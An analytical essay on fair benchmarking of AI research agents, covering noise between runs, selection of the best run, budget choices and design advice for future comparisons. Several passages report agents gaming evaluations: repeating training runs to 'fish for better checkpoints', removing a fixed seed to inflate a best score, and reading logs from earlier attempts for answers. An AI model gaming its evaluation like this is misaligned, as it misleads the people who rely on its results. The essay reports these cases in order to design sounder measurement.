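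This reasoning does not settle whether Opus 5 was ahead of Fable 5 at that point. Fable 5 would have been at about 2,940 steps after 2.9 days, 20 steps behind Opus 5, if it had improved at a constant rate between its records at 24 hours and 8.7 days. Progress usually slows down, which would mean Fable 5 was doing better at 2.9 days than this estimate. But it also made gains late in its run. When it could no longer improve the recipe by changing one setting at a time, it began testing pairs of changes that made the recipe worse separately but better together. One late retest of an earlier idea saved 31 steps.

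### Differences between runs of the same agent

According to Prime Intellect, two runs of the same model in the same harness differ by about 54 steps after 24 hours, 43 after 100 experiments, and 40 after 300,000 output tokens. The 35-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at 24 hours is therefore smaller than the usual gap between two runs of the same agent.

A rough calculation shows how weak the evidence from that gap is. If the results of repeated runs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

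average difference between two runs = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ.

An average difference of 54 steps gives a σ of about 48. Two runs of the same agent would then differ by 35 steps or more about 60% of the time. They would differ by 80 or more, as Sol Pro and Opus 4.8 did at 24 hours, about a quarter of the time.

Most of the middle of the 24-hour ranking is just as uncertain. The runs in fifth to tenth place are within 55 steps of one another, so with slightly better luck on the first day, Opus 4.8 could have placed fifth instead of tenth. The choice of budget changed the order of these runs, but it might reorder a new set of runs differently.

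The gap of 194 steps is much larger than 54, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Prime Intellect does not report how far apart identical runs are after several days, when an early discovery has had more time to make them diverge, or when they stop at different times. The final gap reflects both any difference between the models and the nearly six extra days Fable 5 had.

The smaller differences at equal experiments and equal tokens may be due to how early runs reach these budgets, rather than to more reliable rankings. Most agents complete 100 experiments in less than a day, and many also use 300,000 output tokens in that time. Records have improved less by then, so runs have had less chance to separate.

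### One run chosen from several

Most of the published 24-hour records are the best of at least three runs, because Prime Intellect chose which run to continue after about a day. It did this to reduce the effect of chance without paying for several week-long runs of every model. So a user who starts only one run should expect a worse result.

The size of this advantage follows from the average difference of 54 steps between two runs. For any three runs, the gap between the best and the worst is half the sum of the three pairwise differences, so it averages 1.5 × 54 = 81 steps. If good and bad luck are equally likely, the best run is ahead of the average run by half that gap, or about 40 steps.

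If every model had three starts, each would get about the same benefit, and chance differences between the selected runs would average about 40 steps instead of 54. But "at least three" allows more starts. Under the same assumptions, the best of eight runs would be about 68 steps ahead of the average, so a model with eight starts would be 28 steps ahead of an equally good model with three. That is most of the 35-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5. The leaderboard doesn't list the number of starts, although Prime Intellect has published a ledger of the individual runs.

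Choosing a run after one day also favours runs that make fast early progress. Since Opus 4.8's selected run made most of its progress later, one of its discarded runs might have overtaken it.

The decision to continue a run also affects the final ranking. At 24 hours, DeepSeek V4 Pro was at 3,205 steps, 25 behind Opus 4.8. DeepSeek's run ended after 1.1 days with the same record, while Opus 4.8's continued for three days and reached 3,018. Their final gap of 187 steps is little evidence of how DeepSeek would have done with three days. Qwen3.8 Max was 20 steps behind DeepSeek at 24 hours, but it improved by 105 steps over roughly the next 22 hours.

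Prime Intellect says it kept the healthiest run regardless of the launcher changes. This makes a launcher fault less likely to determine a model's rank, but it can also hide a model's weakness. If an agent gets stuck in two of three runs, the leaderboard may show only the third.

### Equal experiments and output tokens

Prime Intellect defends its ranking by giving each model's best run the same budget in hours, experiments or output tokens. It reports that Fable 5 and Opus 5 lead under all three budgets, and that measuring the budget in experiments instead of hours barely changes the order.

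The published totals support much of this. Opus 5 reached 2,920 steps using 292 experiments and 690,000 output tokens. Leaving out Fable 5, eight runs have higher published experiment counts and eleven used more output tokens, and all of them finished with worse records. Opus 5 was therefore ahead of those eight runs at 292 experiments and ahead of those eleven at 690,000 output tokens.

Switching from hours to experiments has little effect because every agent had the same hardware and their daily experiment rates differed by only about a factor of two. Fable 5 averaged 93 experiments a day and Opus 5 about 101, among the lowest rates on the leaderboard. Their lead did not come from running more experiments per day, although they may have run larger ones.

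Output token use varies far more. Fable 5 averaged about 126,000 a day and Sol Pro about 1.35 million. At those rates, Fable 5 would take 2.4 days to use 300,000 tokens and Sol Pro just over five hours. Sol Pro ranked third at 24 hours but would probably rank lower if the agents were compared at 300,000 output tokens.

Comparing the two leaders at equal tokens instead of equal time could change which one is first. At its average rate, Fable 5 would have used 690,000 output tokens after about 5.5 days. The same straight-line estimate puts it at about 2,845 steps by then, 75 ahead of Opus 5's final record, but slightly behind at an equal time of 2.9 days. These estimates are too rough to determine the winner, but they show that a claim that both models lead does not establish which is better.

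Bakouch found a larger effect in preliminary runs he presented in July 2026. Progress plotted against output tokens instead of time was "a different story", because Claude at max effort used far more tokens than Codex or Kimi. In the August study, the best Claude run used high effort and relatively few output tokens, so plotting against tokens no longer puts Claude at a disadvantage.

Prime Intellect's defence also covers only the three budgets it tested. The leaderboard has no cost column, and the agents compare differently on its larger token column, which appears to count input. Kimi K3 in Prime Agent used 112 million of these tokens to reach 2,930 steps, while Opus 5 used 183 million to reach 2,920. If both had been limited to 112 million, Kimi might have been ahead. The price difference could be larger or smaller than the token difference, depending on what each provider charges and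 how much of the text it had cached.

### Kimi K3 in two harnesses, and the effort checks

Kimi K3 is the only model with two rows. It reached 2,930 steps in Prime Agent and 2,974 in Kimi Code, its native harness. This 44-step gap is smaller than the 54-step gap expected between two runs in the same harness, and at 24 hours the gap was 10 steps. So these rows are not evidence that either harness produces better records.

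The two runs used resources differently. The Prime Agent run made 488 model calls and used 2.2 million output tokens. The Kimi Code run made about 4,000 calls and used six times as much input, but used only 1.4 million output tokens. The leaderboard gives no experiment count for the Prime Agent run, but Karten and colleagues report that it lasted 85.5 hours and included about 90 screening experiments and 19 validated records. At eight trainings per validation, that is about 240 trainings, not counting failed validations. The Kimi Code run lists 713 experiments, but Prime Intellect does not say whether it counts a validation as one experiment or eight.

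The wider comparison by Karten and colleagues, which also found little effect on final records, had only two or three runs of each model in each harness, so it could have missed a fairly large effect. Even with three runs on each side and a σ of 48 steps, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

48 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 39 steps.

At 24 hours, a true difference between harnesses would need to be about 80 steps to stand out clearly from chance. The harness could therefore have a larger effect than most gaps between neighbouring rows without this test detecting it.

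The same limitation applies to effort. Prime Intellect reports that high, xhigh and max effort "often led to close results" in a few extra runs on models such as Fable 5, but it does not give the scores or say how close they were. These runs make it less likely that effort settings explain differences of hundreds of steps, but they cannot rule out an effect of 30 or 40 steps. They are also weak evidence about models that Prime Intellect did not test at several settings.

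Fable 5 ran at high effort and Opus 5 at max, so a higher effort setting is unlikely to explain Fable 5's lead. Opus 5 doesn't seem to have lost experiments to longer reasoning either, because it ran slightly more per day than Fable 5.

### Which differences survive

The clearest difference is between the two leaders and the models near the bottom. At 24 hours, Opus 5 was 160 steps ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro and 195 ahead of Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K2.7. These gaps are three to four times the usual difference between identical runs, and probably too large to be explained by an uneven number of starts. More time did not help Muse Spark much. It ran for 3.7 days and 489 experiments, both more than Opus 5, and finished at 3,232.

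Opus 5's lead over the best of the other companies' models is less secure. At 24 hours, Opus 5 was 55 steps ahead of Sol Pro, about the usual difference between two runs of one agent. Its final record is only ten steps better than Kimi K3's in Prime Agent, although Kimi K3 had about 17 more hours. Fable 5 was 90 steps ahead of Sol Pro at 24 hours, which is stronger evidence, but this still compares only one selected run of each.

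Prime Intellect's percentages are less certain than the order of the leading and trailing models. The baseline recipe passes the public contest's test at 3,250 steps but needs 3,290 under Prime Intellect's rule. The human claim of 2,600 steps comes from the public contest, and Prime Intellect does not report testing it under its rule. If the human recipe also needed 40 more steps, Fable 5 would have closed 86.8% of the gap instead of 81.7%. Every model's percentage would rise by the same proportion, so the ranking would not change.

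The agents' records suggest that measuring noise helped some of them do better with the same number of experiments. Prime Intellect gave them a slightly too large estimate of the noise between training runs. In 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and in 42 it also discovered that repeating a recipe with the same random seed gives a slightly different loss. This variation is much smaller than that between seeds, so an agent can detect small improvements with few training runs by comparing two recipes on the same seed. The agent runs that included a noise measurement were concentrated near the top of the ranking.

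The stronger agents also repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas after changing the recipe. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had already tried under an older recipe. Grok 4.5, by contrast, twice abandoned a useful idea because of bugs in its own code. These examples fit Prime Intellect's view that the quality of experiments matters more than their number. But longer runs gave agents more chances to retest ideas, and Prime Intellect gave more time to runs that were already doing well. Good habits may therefore explain only part of the final gaps between agents.

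## How to run and report a fair comparison

Many of the doubts about Prime Intellect's leaderboard come from decisions made after the runs started, such as which run to continue and for how long. Experimenters can avoid most of these doubts by setting the budget, the number of repeats and the stopping rule before launch. The budget comes first and depends on what they want to find out.

### Matching the budget to the question

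Someone with a deadline needs to know which agent will have the best result when time runs out. The experimenter should give every agent the same hours on the same hardware, and show them all the same clock. Each agent can choose how much work to run in parallel, and should use the harness and effort setting that the person with the deadline would use. Time lost to stalls and provider delays should count towards the limit. The report should give the average score at the deadline and the spread between runs, along with scores at a few earlier times in case the agents rank differently then.

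Someone looking for the cheapest agent needs a target result and a price list. Time and width can vary, up to a generous limit. Some runs will miss the target, and leaving them out makes an unreliable agent look cheap. A better measure is

cost per success = money spent on all runs / number of runs that reached the target.

Suppose agent A costs $500 a run and reaches the target in two of four runs, while agent B costs $800 a run and always reaches it. A then costs $1,000 per success and B costs $800.

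If any single target would be arbitrary, the experimenter can test several spending limits instead. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) describes Induction Labs' FrontierML benchmark, which gives agents 12 hours and either $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing and data. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4, 52.4 and 58.8, respectively. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 25.5 with $10 and 29.6 with $200, so Opus did better with $10 than Kimi did with $200. The article does not say whether the agents' own model calls come out of this budget. If they don't, readers can't tell from the scores which agent is cheaper to use.

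To learn which model makes better research decisions, the experimenter should run every model in the same harness on the same hardware, one experiment at a time, with the same number of fixed-size experiments. This budget doesn't count provider delays or extra reasoning, so each model should run at several effort settings, with the cost of each shown on the chart. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* uses a similar design but limits GPU-hours instead of the number of experiments. A comparison that runs one experiment at a time doesn't measure how well a model would manage eight GPUs.

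An agent's method also needs a budget when the experimenter scores it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the paper's gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the techniques at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method within the task's scope.

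### The event log

A short log is enough to plot a run against any of these budgets. It should begin with the run's model, harness version, effort setting, context window, hardware, budget and instructions. It should then list each model call, experiment, queue wait and stall on its own line, with the start, end, cost, number of GPUs in use and any result. Readers can work out the run's width from these lines.

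The harness or job launcher should write the log, because agents' own accounts are sometimes wrong. A stall is any stretch of time that no other line in the log covers, so it can be identified even if nobody noticed it. But a person or program still has to record the cause, such as the agent stopping or a machine failing.

The log below is for an invented run on a shared cluster that charges $4 per GPU-hour. For brevity, experiments that ran together share a line, and every score is already validated.

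| Minutes | Event | GPUs in use | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Model call | 0 | $1 | |
| 10–40 | Experiments 1 and 2 | 2 | $4 | 12 and 5 |
| 40–50 | Model call | 0 | $1 | |
| 50–80 | Queue wait behind other users | 0 | $0 | |
| 80–110 | Experiment 3 | 1 | $2 | 20 |
| 110–120 | Model call; agent says it has finished | 0 | $1 | |
| 120–180 | Stall until a person replies | 0 | $0 | |
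| 180–190 | Model call | 0 | $1 | |
| 190–220 | Experiments 4 and 5 | 2 | $4 | 18 and 31 |

The agent set three records. Each row of the next table gives one point on the progress curve for each budget. Working time has two columns because the rule could exclude only the queue wait, which other users caused, or both the queue wait and the stall.

| Record | Wall-clock time | Working time (no queue) | Working time (no queue or stall) | Dollars | Experiments |
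|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 min | 40 min | 40 min | $5 | 2 |
| 20 | 110 min | 80 min | 80 min | $8 | 3 |
| 31 | 220 min | 190 min | 130 min | $14 | 5 |

The last gain took as much wall-clock time as the first two together. It took 50 of 130 minutes when the queue and the stall are excluded.

Software that draws these curves has to merge overlapping events before it measures time. The five 30-minute experiments add up to 150 minutes but occupied only 90 minutes of the run. The software also needs a record of whether the GPUs were reserved. With two reserved GPUs, the agent would have avoided the queue and finished after 190 minutes, but the GPUs would have cost about $25 instead of $10.

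### Designs that change one thing at a time

To measure the effect of running experiments in parallel, the experimenter can run the same model in the same harness on a node with eight GPUs. In half of the runs, the job launcher accepts one experiment at a time and spreads it over all eight GPUs. In the other half, it accepts up to eight experiments at a time, each on one GPU. The agent should know its limit from the start, and its other instructions should stay the same. A recipe has to produce the same result on one GPU as on eight, apart from random variation.

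Plotting these runs against the number of experiments shows whether parallel work changed the research. If the average curves match, parallel work only saved time. If the parallel runs are behind after the same number of experiments, the missing feedback made the research worse. A second plot against wall-clock time shows whether the time saved made up for that loss.

Rerunning old models in a new harness separates progress in models from progress in harnesses. Rerunning one old model in its old harness also helps. If its score has changed by more than chance would explain, something else has changed, such as the model the provider serves under that name, and the other old scores may no longer be a sound baseline.

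Settings within a harness can matter as much as the choice of harness. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, contains 134 long tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 51.3 points after 12 hours and GPT-5.5 averaged 48.4. But Opus mostly ran with a context of one million tokens, while GPT-5.5 had 256,000. When the team reduced Opus's context to 200,000 tokens on 42 of the tasks, its score after 12 hours fell by 4.4 points, more than its 2.9-point lead. The lead could come largely from the context setting, although the drop can't be subtracted directly from the lead because it covers only those 42 tasks.

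A fair comparison also tests effort at several settings, with everything else fixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily another change can confound the comparison. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to grade the results, a method they call "shadow evaluation". Opus 4.8 wrote better papers at extra-high effort than in earlier pilot runs without reasoning, and they credit the extra reasoning. But for the main runs, they also told the agents to spend a minimum time exploring ideas. Effort probably explains some of the improvement, since the pilot agents only skimmed the literature, but these runs cannot show how much.

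*MLE-bench* (2024) set an early example by varying the harness, the model, the number of attempts and the compute in separate experiments. This design is clear and needs fairly few runs, but it misses interactions between model and harness.

The date of a run can also favour one model. In the *EdgeBench* runs, GPT-5.4 had far more service interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the first six hours. If an experimenter runs all of one model's attempts during a week when its provider has many interruptions, even 20 repeats will not reveal the problem. It is better to start runs in blocks several days apart, with one run of every agent in each block, in random order and at varying times of day.

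Repeated runs also have to be independent. The British research agency ARIA's *an ai scientist benchmark* (2026) reports that agents that had to discover the rules of a virtual world sometimes looked for the answers in logs left by earlier attempts. ARIA now isolates each run and restricts the agent's memory.

### Runs of unequal length

When runs differ in length, a chart should compare them only over the time that all of them cover. If one run lasted 24 hours and another 72, the comparison ends at hour 24, though the chart can still show the rest of the longer run. Including a very short run would shorten the comparison for all the others. For example, two runs on Prime Intellect's leaderboard lasted only 0.6 days, so it makes sense to leave them out of a 24-hour comparison and list them separately.

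A chart should never continue a finished run as a level line, as if the agent had stopped improving. If the experimenter ended the run, nobody knows what would have happened next. But if the agent stopped by itself before a fixed deadline, the score it had reached is its score at the deadline, because the user would be left with that result. The chart should mark when the agent stopped.

A curve that averages several runs should end when the shortest run ends, because after that the average can change without any run improving. For example, if two runs of an agent have 40 and 80 points after 24 hours and only the stronger one continues, the average jumps from 60 to 80 although neither run has improved.

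The shared span also depends on whether the chart measures time or money. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent six days and $3,000 of model credits. On one of the two research questions, Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw used nearly all the time but only $1,235. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex spent the full $3,000 in just over two days. The runs therefore share about two days on a chart of time and $1,235 on a chart of model spending. At a steady rate, GPT-5.6 Sol would have spent $1,235 in less than a day.

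Comparing the agents at either point would require the drafts they had at the time. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* copied each agent's work at fixed intervals and scored the copies on a hidden test, without showing the agent the results. Such copies let an experimenter choose a shared span later and also capture progress by agents that rarely submit anything.

Extrapolating a short run is tempting but usually unsafe. The average scores on *EdgeBench* closely follow the curve

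*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹 / *t*)^β),

where *S*ₘₐₓ is the highest score the curve approaches, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time it takes to reach half of that, and β sets how steep the rise is. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the scores up to hour 12 with a typical error of less than one point. But this holds for averages over 134 tasks. On single tasks, scores often stayed level for hours and then jumped, as they do in the NanoGPT speedrun, so a smooth curve fitted to one run says little about its next day.

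### How many repeats a gap needs

The number of repeats depends on how large the gap is compared with the usual variation between runs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same agent and Δ is the true gap between two agents' averages, then

runs needed per agent ≈ 16σ² / Δ².

This gives about an 80% chance of detecting the gap with the usual 5% significance test. On Prime Intellect's task, σ is about 48 steps after 24 hours. The table assumes that four gaps from the leaderboard are the true gaps.

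| Gap at 24 hours | Example | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 35 steps | Fable 5 and Opus 5 | 31 |
| 55 steps | Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 13 |
| 80 steps | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Opus 4.8 | 6 |
| 160 steps | Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 |

The formula somewhat underestimates the runs needed when that number is small, because the experimenter also has to estimate σ from the same few runs. Three runs per agent is a sensible minimum even for a very large gap. At Athanor's price of $3.49 per GPU-hour, one day on an eight-GPU node costs about $670, so 31 runs would cost nearly $21,000 per agent before any model calls. For a gap of 35 steps, reporting a tie will often be more reasonable.

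If success is rare, a few repeats can miss it. Garikaparthi and colleagues' main agent beat the strongest baseline in one run out of 15. If that were its true success rate on every task, three runs would all fail 81% of the time, and it would take 44 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Graded scores carry more information than pass/fail results, so they can distinguish between agents in fewer runs. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) reran Terminal-Bench and found that models with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on a quantity the tests did not measure. The paper recommends graded scores, with cost on a separate axis.

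The average and the best result measure different things, and the best result rises with the number of attempts. ARIA (2026) reported the best of three runs in each virtual world on one benchmark, but made 50 attempts per configuration on another to see how results varied and how agents failed. In an extreme case, while ByteDance's team was developing *EdgeBench*, an agent playing the game NetHack removed a fixed random seed after recognising that more variation would improve its chance of a high score. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, but its average was 484.

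Agents can also benefit from chance within a run. In InnovationEval, both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Experimenters should therefore rerun the final training recipe themselves, with random seeds the agent never used, and report that score.

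A run that the experimenter chose to continue needs fresh repeats for a similar reason. Suppose an experimenter starts three runs and continues only the best one from hour 24 to hour 96. Part of its lead at hour 24 was luck, so its final score probably overstates what the agent usually achieves. To estimate the usual result, the experimenter has to start new runs, take all of them to hour 96 regardless of their scores at hour 24, and average their final scores without including the chosen run.

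Alternatively, the experimenter can treat the selection as part of the method and repeat the whole procedure, three starts and one continuation, several times for each agent. Each repetition uses 144 node-hours, so the chart should plot it at 144 rather than at the 96 used by the winning run.

### Old results that nobody can rerun

Sometimes a model is no longer available or a rerun would cost too much. If the old run has a full log, researchers can still cut its curve at a shared span or plot it against dollars or experiments. Without a log, the best remedy is to label the run with its harness, effort setting, width, hardware, run length and number of starts, marking any unrecorded detail as "unknown". A label such as Prime Intellect's "serial era" helps only if readers can find out what it means.

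It is better to show the old runs in a separate panel when they differ from the new ones in something that changes the research itself, such as width or harness. Readers can then compare the old runs with one another, and no trend line connects them to the new ones. If one old model is still available, the experimenter can run it under the new conditions and show it in both panels. The difference between its two scores gives a rough estimate of how much the conditions affect the results.

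No single correction fits every model, so it is better to leave a gap in the new chart than to use a multiplier to estimate where the old points would fall.

### What recent benchmarks disclose

Two unrelated benchmarks are called FrontierML, so a chart should name the developer as well as the benchmark. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes the one by the startup Synthetic Sciences, which gives agents 12 hours and H100 GPUs for each of 25 research problems and requires them to devise their own measures of progress. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 0.523. Induction Labs' benchmark also has a 12-hour limit, but its scores are not comparable with these.

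The research community OpenRSI has published a preview of its OpenRSI Index, in which agents try to improve on human recipes for developing large AI models. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems improving AI systems.

The table lists what these projects state about the points above. For InnovationEval, the two FrontierML benchmarks and the OpenRSI Index, it relies on a summary, news articles and a preview page, so the developers may have disclosed details that are marked with a dash in those rows.

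| Project | Budget per run | Harness and effort | Waiting and interventions | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeBench | 12 hours; 28 or 72 for some tasks | Harness and context window for each model; no effort setting in the main set-up | Service interruptions stay in the clock | Three per task and model; marks scores based on fewer |
| InnovationEval | 3,000 GPU-hours | — | — | — |
| FrontierML (Synthetic Sciences) | 12 hours with H100s | Developer's own virtual laboratory | Agent records for 15 of 25 problems | — |
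| FrontierML (Induction Labs) | 12 hours; $10, $50 or $200 | — | — | — |
| OpenRSI Index | 5,815 to 20,864 H100-hours in three sample tasks | — | — | — |
| Shadow evaluations | Six days, $3,000 of model credits, and GPU credits | Both stated for every run | Usage over time, resets and human interventions | One main run per paper, two pilots, one check with another agent |

The shadow evaluations come closest to full disclosure. Kirgis and colleagues plot time, model spending and GPU spending together for both main runs. They report that a software bug forced 14 resets in one run and five in the other, and that they extended the deadline by 24 hours after the agents had submitted drafts. Their check with GPT-5.6 Sol changed the model, the harness and the effort setting at once, so it cannot show which model is better. It still supports their main conclusion, because that agent failed in much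 the same ways.

*EdgeBench* has far more runs, but it treats interruptions inconsistently. ByteDance's team counts delays toward run time because users would face them too, so an interruption that slows a run lowers the score. However, the scores include only valid runs, so an interruption that ruins a run may not affect the score. GPT-5.4 had fewer valid runs, partly because of service failures.

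Repeats will be hardest to afford on the OpenRSI Index. One sample task, on designing optimizers, allows 18,432 H100-hours per run, or 128 GPUs running for six days. At $3.49 per GPU-hour, each run would cost about $64,000, and comparing two agents with six runs each would cost about $770,000. The task involves training models of six sizes. Training the three smallest takes 76 GPU-hours in total, compared with 2,932 for the largest alone, so experimenters could repeat runs on the small models and run the full task only once or twice per agent. The repeats would show how much each agent's results vary at small sizes, but the agents might rank differently at the largest.
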